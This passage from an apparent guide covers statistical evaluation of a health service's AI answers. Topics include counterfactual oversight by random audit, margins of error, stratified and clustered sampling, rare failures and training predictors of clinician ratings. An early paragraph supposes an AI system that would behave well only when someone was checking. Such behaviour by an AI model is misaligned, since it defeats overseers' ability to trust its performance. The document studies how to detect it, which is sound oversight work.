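In two essays on the website Arbital, Christiano explains why the random draw should come after the system has acted. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an automated system tosses a heavily biased coin before each decision. If the coin lands heads, perhaps once in 100,000 decisions, the system consults a person, whose reply may arrive long after the decision. Whichever way the coin lands, the system acts on its own prediction of what the person would say. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* compares this scheme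 with the ordinary practice of labelling some data, training a system and then releasing it. Under *counterfactual oversight*, people keep labelling a random subset of the live cases. Any case may be chosen, but only after the system has dealt with it.

If the health service draws its 600 answers on the last day of the month, the system has already written all 200,000, so the draw can't influence what they say. The random number generator selects answers without using their contents, so a dangerous answer has the same 0.3% chance of selection as an excellent one. Apart from luck, dangerous answers therefore make up the same share of the rated answers as of the unrated ones. The same is true of long answers, answers about children and any other kind of answer.

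If the system does well on the rated answers, it must also do well on the unrated ones, within the margin of error. To do noticeably worse on the unrated answers, it would have to respond to something that differed between the two groups, such as the hour or the wording of the request. Anyone who knew about that difference could then guess, better than chance, which answers the service would draw. Since nobody can predict the draw, no such difference exists. This argument assumes nothing about how the system works or what it is trying to do, so it applies even to a system that would behave well only when someone was checking.

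This method depends on the draw being unpredictable. If clinicians always rated the first 20 answers each morning, a system trained on their ratings could become good at the questions people ask in the morning, without any intent to deceive. Christiano doubts that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator, and for today's health service an ordinary one would be enough.

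The service could also randomly select each answer for rating with a 0.3% chance as it goes out, so clinicians could start rating straight away. The number of ratings would then vary, mostly between about 550 and 650 a month. The system must not have access to the result of the selection before it answers.

The guarantee covers only the period from which the sample was drawn, so a new version of the system released in April needs new ratings. Christiano proposes to keep collecting ratings for as long as the system runs. The guarantee doesn't correct for the raters' shared blind spots, which affect rated and unrated answers alike. It also doesn't prevent harm that happens before anyone can respond. Christiano counts the delay before rating as an advantage, because a person can spend hours on a decision that the machine made in seconds. That is reasonable for a long series of small decisions,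 but not for a single answer that could seriously harm a patient. Christiano also concedes that a system able to cut people out of the process could cut them out of the rating too.

### The margin of error

The calculation is old, but developers of AI systems have often left it out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that they tended to print the highest test score in bold without checking whether the lead could be luck. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed treating test questions as a random sample from a much larger population and printing the standard error beside every score. For *n* independent ratings with standard deviation *s*, or a share *p* of acceptable answers, the formulas are:

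standard error of the mean = s / √n

standard error of the share = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With 600 ratings, the margin for the mean is again plus or minus 0.08 points. If clinicians find 480 of the 600 acceptable, the share is 80% and its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 600) = 0.0163, which gives a margin of plus or minus 3.2 percentage points. The managers can then report 80%, with an interval from 76.8% to 83.2%.

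The size of the population hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. Strictly, the service should multiply the standard error by √(1 − n/N), where N is the number of answers in the population, but for 600 out of 200,000 that factor is 0.998. A service with 20 million answers a month would need the same 600 ratings for the same margin. A small clinic that rated 600 of its 1,000 answers would have a margin of 2.0 points instead of 3.2, but the smaller margin would apply only to that month's answers, not to similar ones in the future.

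The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent ratings approximately follow. The approximation gets worse as samples shrink or as the share nears 0% or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on simulated results with known true accuracy (CLT stands for central limit theorem, the mathematical result behind the approximation). With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that repeatedly resamples the data, also did poorly.

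Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a simple share. The *Wilson interval* includes every possible true share that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, but it calculates the standard error from the possible share instead of the observed one. That prevents the interval from shrinking to nothing when every answer is acceptable. Its ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

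The *Bayesian interval* is based on the assumption that, before any ratings, every share of acceptable answers from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After S acceptable answers out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval is its middle 95%. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary. The table compares all the intervals for a group of 20 rated answers.

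| Method | 19 of 20 acceptable | 20 of 20 acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

For the whole month's result of 480 out of 600, the Wilson interval is 76.6% to 83.0%, almost the same as the normal interval. Miller recommended the normal approximation for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of questions, but they see no fixed sample size at which it becomes safe. The Wilson interval takes one line of code, so the service may as well use it every month.

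### Comparing two months

If the share acceptable falls from 80% in March to 75% in April, the managers will want to know whether the system got worse. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two months' squared standard errors, here about 2.4 points. The 5-point fall is just over two standard errors, so it is narrowly statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

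That makes 600 ratings sound sufficient, but it isn't, because the sample won't reproduce the true fall exactly. The *power* of a comparison is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. If the true share fell from 80% to 75%, two samples of 600 would detect it only about 55% of the time. For 80% power at the 5% level, each month needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 ratings

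The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The formula divides by the square of the change, so detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many ratings. With 600 ratings a month, the service has an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 73%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller fall.

Averaging the existing five-point scores can detect a decline with fewer ratings than counting acceptable answers. If all the scores drift down together and roughly follow a bell curve, a fall from 80% to 75% acceptable corresponds to a drop of about 0.17 in the average rating. About 560 ratings a month would detect that drop with the same power. In this case, reducing a five-point score to a yes or no throws away nearly half the information. The average wouldn't help if a few answers became dangerous while the rest improved slightly.

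Comparing two versions of the system before release is easier, because both can answer the same 600 questions. Some questions are hard for both versions, and this shared difficulty cancels when the service subtracts one version's rating from the other's. If the paired ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with separate questions. Miller strongly recommends paired comparisons, but the paper's worked example contains an arithmetic error. Miller takes the reduction in variance to be a third, and so calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. Miller's own formula gives a reduction of a half and about 730 questions, so the paper's advice to write at least 1,000 is more cautious than its example requires.

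### Small groups of answers

A random sample can give a precise overall average but imprecise averages for small groups. If 2% of the answers concern children's medicines, a random sample of 600 will contain about 12 of them, and an estimate of 80% from those 12 would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points.

*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) found the same difficulty in HealthBench, OpenAI's public set of 5,000 test conversations about health. The study identified 332 conversations about mental health, of which 26.8% were about postpartum depression and 0.9%, or three conversations, were about psychosis. Average scores for mental health differed from the overall scores by less than 0.05, where the maximum score is 1, but an average that includes only three conversations about psychosis shows little about how a system responds to it.

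*Stratified sampling* guarantees each group enough ratings. The service divides the log into groups, called *strata*, draws at random within each one, and weights each stratum's average by its share of the population:

estimate = sum of (population share × stratum average)

standard error = √(sum of (population share² × stratum variance / ratings in stratum))

Suppose 10% of the answers are about medicines, and 50% of those and 83.3% of the others are acceptable, so 80% of all answers are acceptable. The table shows the margins, in percentage points, for three ways of dividing the 600 ratings.

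| Ratings on medicines | Ratings on other answers | Margin for medicines | Margin overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 540 | 12.7 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 400 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 300 | 300 | 5.7 | 3.8 |

Dividing the ratings in proportion, as in the top row, barely improves on a plain random draw, whose overall margin is 3.2. Moving ratings to the group that matters most helps more. Giving medicines 200 ratings nearly halves the margin for that group and adds only 0.3 points to the overall margin. The managers must then use the weights when they calculate the overall average, because a plain average of those 600 ratings would be 72%, wrongly suggesting that performance had fallen by 8 points.

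### Rare failures

Some failures are so serious that the managers want to know whether they happen at all. Suppose none of the 600 answers is dangerous. The normal approximation then gives a rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, so it is better to find the highest rate that could plausibly have produced no dangerous answers. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that all 600 are safe is (1 − *r*)⁶⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.5%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of ratings. Even with no dangerous answers in the sample, there could be up to about 1,000 a month.

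Finding one dangerous answer also leaves the monthly total very uncertain. The best estimate is then 333 dangerous answers a month, but the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 8 to about 1,850. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, the service would need about 30,000 ratings with no failures, which is more than four years of its budget.

An automated detector can help find such answers. Suppose 20 answers in the month are dangerous, and a detector flags 95% of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. It flags about 2,000 answers in total, of which 19 are dangerous. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If clinicians read 300 of the flagged answers, they will find nearly three dangerous ones on average, while a random sample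 of 600 answers from the whole month would usually contain none.

The service can prove that a problem exists by rating flagged answers. To prove that the problem is rare, it also has to sample unflagged answers, since the detector may be missing a kind of danger that nobody has thought of. If the service uses the other 300 ratings on unflagged answers and all 300 are safe, up to 1% of all unflagged answers, or nearly 2,000 a month, could still be dangerous.

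### Several answers from one user

A clinician who has read a long conversation can rate its other answers quickly, so the service may want to draw whole conversations instead of single answers. But answers in the same conversation tend to be alike, because the same vague description of a symptom can spoil all of them. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more than any other answers to 1 for identical. With *m* answers from each conversation, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

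design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the service rates five answers from each of 120 conversations, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 2.2, so the 600 ratings give as much precision as 273 independent ones, and the margin of error on the share of acceptable answers grows from 3.2 to 4.7 points. Rating several answers per conversation may still give more precision for the same rating time. If the first answer in a conversation takes five minutes to rate and each of the others takes one, experts can rate 1,667 answers from 333 conversations in the time they would need to rate 600 answers from separate conversations. Those 1,667 ratings are equivalent to about 760 independent ones.

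After such a draw, the service can calculate a *clustered standard error*, which adds a term to the ordinary variance for how much the scores of answers in the same conversation deviate from the average in the same direction. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44. If the service instead draws single answers at random, that month's average doesn't need the adjustment, even if a few users come up twice.

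The adjustment fails when there are few groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates with changeable names and numbers. Across repeated draws, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time, and intervals from resampling whole templates contained it 85% of the time. On a coding test, Qiu drew all 40 tasks from a single software project. Intervals from resampling whole projects never contained the true score, because there was no second project to compare with.

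Qiu estimated ρ from earlier results and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for a model's average score on single attempts. The health service could likewise estimate ρ from a few previous months. It shouldn't use a value from elsewhere, since ρ was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates and about 0.04 for the coding projects.

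### Missing ratings and early looks

Clinicians won't return every rating. Suppose they rate 540 of the 600 answers and accept 432, which is again 80%. If they skipped the other 60 at random, the margin of error is only slightly wider. But they may have skipped the longest and most confusing answers. If all 60 were unacceptable, the true share in the sample would be 72%, and if all were acceptable, it would be 82%. That range is wider than the margin of error, and drawing 60 replacement answers doesn't narrow it, because clinicians would skip the confusing ones among those too.

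A better remedy is to choose 20 of the 60 at random and pay as much as necessary to get them rated. If clinicians accept half of these, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. The service can also add a "cannot judge" option, which at least separates answers that lack context from those that a clinician never opened.

Managers can also mislead themselves by testing too often. When nothing has changed, a single test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20. If managers test all the ratings collected so far at the end of each week and react to any significant result, the chance of at least one false alarm over four weeks is about 13%. To keep that chance at 5%, they can test only at the end of the month, or require a stricter level of about 1.8% at each of the four weekly tests. Testing 20 subgroups separately causes the same problem, because in a typical month one of them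 will look significantly worse even when nothing has changed.

### A clinician audit of ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI published results from expert ratings of ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from a new version of GPT-5 and earlier models. A written guide described desirable and undesirable behaviour for each type of conversation. Compared with the older GPT-4o, the new model gave 39% fewer undesired responses in conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms (677 responses), 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm (630), and 42% fewer in those where users seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot (507).

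OpenAI reports the sample sizes but no margins of error. If each model produced half of the 677 responses, and half of GPT-4o's were undesired, a rough 95% interval for the 39% reduction in undesired responses would be about 26% to 50%. This is clear evidence of improvement, but not of any difference between the types of conversation.

The experts agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two experts who each marked a random 30% of responses as undesired would agree 58% of the time. OpenAI calls the agreement fair. Random disagreement tends to shrink measured differences, so the real improvement on these conversations may be larger than the measured one.

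OpenAI deliberately selected difficult conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates don't represent ChatGPT's average performance in ordinary traffic. Selecting them made sense because, by OpenAI's estimate, only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a random sample of 1,800 messages would probably contain none. But the reduction in bad responses across all conversations with such signs could be larger or smaller than the 39% measured on these difficult ones.

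Selecting hard cases can also exaggerate progress. In separate automated tests by OpenAI, the share of compliant responses about mental health rose from 27% for the previous GPT-5 to 92% for the new one. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the tests, which were built around cases that existing models handled poorly. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, since the quality of a model's answers to the same message can vary. A new model would therefore score somewhat better on those cases even if it were no better overall. Luck may explain some of the 65-point rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

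OpenAI's later work in this area has used experts differently. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports internal tests on simulated high-risk conversations but gives no new figures for agreement between clinicians. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presents a test that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, two experts independently wrote the grading criteria for each of 1,215 synthetic conversations and a third reviewed them, but a language model graded the responses. The research organisation Transluce also used automated judges in its independent evaluation in August 2026, which covered 77 versions of AI models and more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Over 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the behaviours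 that the judges checked for.

These tests are far larger than any panel of clinicians could manage, and they compare models fairly because each one is tested with the same simulated users. But none of the tests repeats the October 2025 ratings on a newer model, and by May 2026 ChatGPT's default model had already changed to GPT-5.5 Instant.

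## Training a model to predict expert ratings

The service needs a predictor to find the bad answers among the 199,400 that no clinician read. Some predictors work without any ratings and others need thousands, so the choice depends mostly on how many ratings the service can spare.

### From a prompt to a trained model

An LLM judge can score answers without any expert ratings, using only a prompt that contains the rubric, the conversation and the answer. But its scores can be far from the clinicians' because it hasn't learned from their ratings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small open models with human raters and found correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34. Both models scored too high. LLaMA-3-8B's scores differed from the human ratings by 28 points on average and averaged 23 points too high, so most of its error came from overrating.

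The service can add a few answers to the prompt together with the scores that clinicians gave them. This doesn't change the model's weights. A developer can only optimize the choice of examples, by trying several sets and keeping the one that best predicts other ratings. The examples may not improve the predictions. *ALMA* (2024) describes a model that sees some examples and replies with a whole number from 0 to 10 as performing poorly. *ALMA* instead trained the judge on good examples and had it produce finer scores. Current models are much stronger, so the service should test rated examples itself before ruling them out.

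The service can correct the judge's scores using a few dozen clinician ratings. Suppose the judge's average is 4.6 and the clinicians' average on the same answers is 4.1. The service fits a straight line, predicted rating = a + b × judge's score, choosing a and b to minimize a *loss*, a measure of how badly the predictions fit. The usual loss for ratings is the squared error, (clinician's rating − predicted rating)², averaged over the rated answers. The best line might be 0.9 + 0.7 × score, which turns a 5 into a 4.4 and a 2 into a 2.3. This takes few ratings because there are only two numbers to estimate. But a rising line never changes the order of the answers, so if the judge ranks a dangerous answer above a good one, the corrected scores will too. Improving the order requires more information about each answer, such as the judge's replies to several different questions.

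The most flexible option is to *fine-tune* a language model, which means continuing its training on the rated answers. Developers replace the model's output layer with one that produces a single number, then adjust weights throughout the model to reduce the squared error of its predictions. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ratings of 91 machine-written summaries and 106 machine translations. Readers recruited online rated each text from 0 to 6 on four qualities, including clarity and complexity, and the researchers averaged 10 to 20 ratings per text. On texts held out of training, the best fine-tuned models explained 29% of the variance in average ratings for summaries and 41% for translations.

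A much simpler model did almost as well as the fine-tuned one. The researchers computed 121 properties of each text, such as sentence length and vocabulary variety, and fitted a linear regression to the 20 most useful. Its typical error on summaries was 0.89 points, compared with 0.84 for the fine-tuned model. Adding the 20 properties to the fine-tuned models raised the variance explained to 37% and 47%. This gain is useful, but it should also worry a health service. Sentence length may be a fair guide to how clear a summary seems, but a medical predictor that relied on it could give a high rating to a fluent answer with the wrong dose.

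The table lists the four options. The label counts come from the studies in this section. The upper end for fine-tuning comes from *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which says that reward models typically need "thousands of labels".

| Predictor | Input | What the ratings determine | Loss | Ratings used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with a rubric | Rubric and answer | Nothing | None | 0 |
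| Judge shown examples | Rubric, answer and rated examples | Which examples to show | None | A few |
| Regression on judge scores | One or more scores for the answer | How much each score counts | Squared error or log loss | About 40 to 740 |
| Fine-tuned model | The answer's text | The weights inside the model | Squared error, or log loss for comparisons | About 1,000 to several thousand |

With 500 ratings for training, the health service falls in the range where regression on a judge's scores looks most promising.

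### Many questions and many raters

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues found in *LLM-Rubric* (2025) that a judge's answers to narrow questions can be useful even when its overall score is nearly worthless. They studied conversations in which an AI assistant helped people with Microsoft's cloud software. Their rubric had nine multiple-choice questions, eight on matters such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality, and one on the user's overall satisfaction, from 1 to 4.

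The method puts each question to a language model separately and records the probability that the model gives to each possible reply, not just the likeliest one. A 3 with 55% probability therefore counts differently from a 3 with 95%. All these probabilities form a list of numbers, **x**. A small neural network then converts **x** into the probabilities that a particular human rater, *a*, would give each reply:

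z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x])

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)[1; z₁])

probabilities for question i = softmax((Vᵢ + Vᵢᵃ)[1; z₂])

Each line multiplies its input by a table of weights. The function σ is nonlinear, which lets the network learn relationships that aren't straight lines, and softmax turns the last set of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. All raters share the weights W and V, but each rater has their own weights, marked *a*. This lets the network learn what makes a conversation good from everyone's scores, while using each rater's own scores to learn whether that person is harsh or cares unusually about citations.

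Training minimizes the log loss, which is −log(p) for each rating, where p is the probability the network assigned to the rater's actual reply. The loss is 0.51 when p is 0.6 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The network trains first on all nine questions and then only on overall satisfaction. Its single predicted rating is the average of the four possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings of 250 artificial conversations. The ratings came from a pool of 24 trained raters, and nearly every conversation received three. For the test, 13 of the raters held 223 real conversations with the assistants, each rating the conversations they had held. The language model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

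| Predictor of overall satisfaction | Typical error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model's likeliest reply | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| The model's average reply | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Network using only the satisfaction question | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Network using all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Predicting the same average score for every conversation gives an error of 0.82, which is lower than the error of the language model's own estimates of user satisfaction. Showing the model rated examples made no significant difference in a pilot, but the eight extra questions made a large difference.

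The two figures in the bottom row are hard to reconcile, though. The real ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so with a correlation of 0.35 across all of them, the typical error would be at least about 0.75. An error of 0.42 would require a correlation of about 0.85. Both figures could be right if the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each rater and then averaged the results. In that case, most of the fall in error would come from knowing which raters are harsh, and the modest correlation would better indicate how well the method ranks conversations.

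Without the rater-specific weights, the correlation fell to 0.20 and the error rose to 0.60. When the researchers gave the network each rater's actual replies to the eight narrow questions, the correlation rose to 0.72. So the network combined the replies well, and its predictions were less accurate mainly because GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the narrow questions differently from the raters. A better language model should reduce that difference.

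The method did reasonably well with 20% of its training data, or about 150 ratings, and stopped improving at about 80% of the data. The health service could collect enough ratings to use it. If six clinicians share 500 training ratings, each supplies about 83, compared with an average of 31 per rater in the study. The service can then predict the rating each of the six would give a new answer and average these predictions.

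### Letting the ratings choose the questions

Hashemi and colleagues wrote their questions by hand. AutoMetrics generates candidate questions automatically and uses the ratings to decide which ones matter. The ratings can be as crude as a thumbs up or down. The method has four steps:

1. *Generate.* A language model writes prompts for 17 judges. Ten score a single criterion, five have a full rubric, one uses rated examples, and one has a prompt that software has tuned against the ratings.
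2. *Retrieve.* A search program and a language model compare descriptions of these judges, and of 48 existing measures of text quality, with a description of the task. They keep the 30 that look most relevant.
3. *Regress.* A regression weights the 30 by how well they predict the ratings, keeps the top five and recalculates the weights. It drops any generated judge that ends up with a negative weight.
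4. *Report.* The software lists the chosen measures and their weights, so that a person can spot one that makes no sense.

Ordinary regression would fail at the third step. With 30 measures and perhaps 40 ratings, it could fit the ratings closely by giving huge positive and negative weights to measures that are almost the same. AutoMetrics uses *partial least squares* instead. Let X be a table with a row for each rated output and a column for each measure, all on a common scale, and let y be the ratings. The method finds the weights w, with squares adding up to 1, that maximize

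cov(Xw, y)²

It then multiplies the combined score t = Xw by a single number, β = (t·y)/(t·t), to get predicted ratings. In this simple version, each measure's weight is proportional to its covariance with the ratings. Two nearly identical measures therefore get similar weights, and both contribute to the prediction.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five sets of human feedback. They measured success with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of outputs that the predictor puts in the same order as people do, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. A τ of 0.38 means that the predictor orders about 69% of pairs correctly, leaving ties aside. All the judges in the table used the language model Qwen3-32B. DnA-Eval is an earlier method in which the model picks three criteria and their weights without any ratings.

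| Task | Best existing measure | Fine-tuned model | LLM judge | DnA-Eval | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Code suggestions | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

AutoMetrics came first on every task, but usually not by much. Over five repeated runs, its 95% interval overlapped with the next-best method's on four of the five tasks. The paper reports a gain of up to 33.4% over an LLM judge, but its own figures for product descriptions give about 40%. With a different model, GPT-4o-mini, the method did no better than chance on travel plans (τ = −0.03), a task with only 37 training examples.

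The more useful finding for a project with few ratings is that the method doesn't need many. On the three larger sets of feedback, accuracy stopped rising at about 80 training examples, although the researchers tried as many as 640. With fewer than 80, it was safer to leave out the 48 existing measures, because some of them matched the ratings by chance. The plateau is specific to this method, since a regression with five inputs stops improving after relatively few examples, and a more flexible model might keep improving.

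The health service could therefore fit such a predictor with a sixth of one month's ratings. It would have to refit the predictor whenever it changed the language model that runs the judges, because Ryan and colleagues found that measures built with one model did worse when run with another.

### Testing the predictor

The service has kept 100 of its 600 ratings as test data. The answers with these ratings should be a random sample of the month's answers, or the measured errors will apply to a different mix of questions. If several answers come from one conversation, they should all go into the training data or all into the test data. Otherwise the predictor can seem more accurate than it is by recognizing conversations from its training data. Hashemi and colleagues split their artificial conversations this way because each had several ratings.

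The correlation between predicted and actual ratings on the test answers shows how well the predictor ranks them. The *mean error*, the average of predicted minus actual ratings, shows whether its ratings are too high overall. If the correlation is 0.6, the predictor's errors are typically 0.8 points, so the mean error on 100 test answers has a margin of about ±0.16. That is enough to easily detect a predictor that rates answers half a point too high, but probably not one that rates them 0.1 too high.

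A predictor can have a mean error of zero and still rate good answers too high and bad ones too low. A predictor is *calibrated* if its predictions match the clinicians' ratings on average at every level of the prediction. Among answers with a predicted rating of 2, the clinicians' average should be 2, and among those with a predicted 70% chance of being acceptable, 70% should be acceptable. The service can check this by sorting the test answers by predicted rating, dividing them into five groups of 20 and comparing the averages in each group. Each clinician average will have a standard error of about 0.2, so this only detects large errors in calibration. Hashemi and colleagues' network was well calibrated. Its probabilities were within 5 percentage points of the actual frequencies on average, for each of the four possible scores. However, if 80% of answers are acceptable, a predictor that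 gives every answer an 80% chance is also perfectly calibrated, and it is useless for distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

Calibration over the whole month can also hide errors that cancel out. The predictor might rate answers about children's medicines too high and all other answers slightly too low. A random test set of 100 will include only about two answers on children's medicines, so the service needs a stratified test set, as it did for the audit.

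The predictor can also be tested on answers that have been deliberately made worse. Ryan and colleagues had a language model write worse versions of outputs from three of their tasks, and AutoMetrics gave the worse version a lower score 81% to 98% of the time, depending on the task. The service could alter answers to include a wrong dose or leave out a warning. These tests show whether the predictor gives lower scores to answers with known faults, but not how often those faults occur.

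A second LLM judge cannot replace test ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.53, well above either model's correlation with people's scores. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

Agreement between judges can still help decide which answers experts should rate. *Metric Match* estimates a judge's correlation with human raters from only 5 to 50 labels. It draws 20 random subsets of the outputs and picks the one in which the judge's agreement with other language models is closest to its agreement on the full set. Experts then rate that subset. Across 15 sets of ratings, this reduced the average error of the estimate by 19% compared with a random sample, so about a third fewer labels gave the same accuracy. In a single trial, though, the chosen subset beat a random one only 54% of the time.

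### Comparing the predictor with another expert

Whether a correlation of 0.6 is good depends on how well clinicians predict one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 LLM judges with human raters, and 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human ratings. Of those, only 27 also matched people's exact scores about as closely as people matched one another's, after correction for chance.

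*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares a language model with human raters more directly. It leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether that rater or the model agrees better with the remaining raters, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. The test supports using the model if it does better in at least half of these comparisons. However, the same people have to rate every item, which is rarely possible when a large panel shares the work.

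Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their test draws a random set of items with three human ratings for each and calculates the raters' agreement. It then replaces one of the three ratings for each item with the model's and calculates agreement again. The test repeats this many times, and the model passes if there is 95% confidence that the swap raises disagreement by no more than 10%. For example, if agreement among people is 0.50, agreement after the swap can be as low as 0.45.

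About 100 items were often enough for a clear result. The health service needs three ratings per answer, so it would use 300 ratings, or half a month's budget. Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 language models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%, and in 47% when each model used whichever of five prompting methods worked best for it. The result depended mainly on the task, so a model that passes on product reviews may fail on health answers. A model that passes can replace a typical rater, but its ratings may still not reflect the views of a minority, such as the one psychiatrist in three who puts safety first.

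OpenAI compared its automatic grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians when it released HealthBench in 2025. The grader decides whether a health answer meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas report that its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement between physicians. A grader that always said yes would match 77% of the physicians' judgements, so HealthBench also used *macro F1*. The F1 score for yes combines the share of the grader's yes verdicts that match the physicians' with the share of the physicians' yes verdicts that the grader also gives. Macro F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for no. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, compared with about 0.44 for a grader that always said yes, which suggests it had learned a good deal about when physicians object.

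Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a later medical study by Bedi and colleagues, in which a jury of several language models had a reliability of 0.47 with clinicians, slightly above the 0.43 between clinicians themselves. Rater noise could explain this difference, so the result does not show that the models judge medicine better than doctors do.

### The ceiling set by rater noise

Let R be one clinician's rating of an answer. It is the sum of the answer's quality Q, meaning the average rating that a very large panel would give it, and an error E that has nothing to do with Q. The reliability of a single rating is the variance of Q divided by the variance of R. Now let P be the predicted rating of an answer that the predictor hasn't seen. If P is unrelated to the clinician's error, then cov(P, R) = cov(P, Q), and dividing by the standard deviations gives

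correlation(P, R) = correlation(P, Q) × √reliability

Even a perfect predictor of underlying quality would have a correlation of only √reliability with single ratings, because the clinician's errors are unpredictable. With a reliability of 0.6, this ceiling is √0.6, or about 0.77. If the service measures a correlation of 0.6 with single ratings, dividing by √0.6 gives the predictor's correlation with underlying quality, which is also about 0.77.

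Clinicians make errors, so two clinicians' ratings of the same answer have a correlation of only 0.6. A predictor whose correlation with a clinician's ratings is also 0.6 therefore tracks quality as well as one clinician's rating does. A predictor can reach a correlation between 0.6 and 0.77, and so beat the agreement between clinicians, without superhuman insight, by being less erratic than a person with five minutes per answer. The jury's 0.47 may be an example of beating clinicians' agreement this way, because averaging several models removes some of their noise, while the clinician it is compared with gives only a single rating.

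The ceiling would be only 0.30 to 0.55 for the three psychiatrists whose reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. A developer who doesn't know about the ceiling might spend months trying to improve a predictor that is already close to it.

A predictor with rater-specific weights can also learn how severely each clinician rates. This adds 0.1 to the share of the variance it can predict and raises the ceiling to √0.7, or 0.84. The predictor can then match individual ratings better, but the managers learn nothing more about which answers are good.

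Collecting more ratings of each test answer also raises the ceiling. The average of m clinicians' ratings has a reliability of

m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one rating. The table shows the effect when r is 0.6 and the predictor's correlation with quality is 0.77.

| Clinicians per test answer | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation | Correlation the service would measure |
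|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

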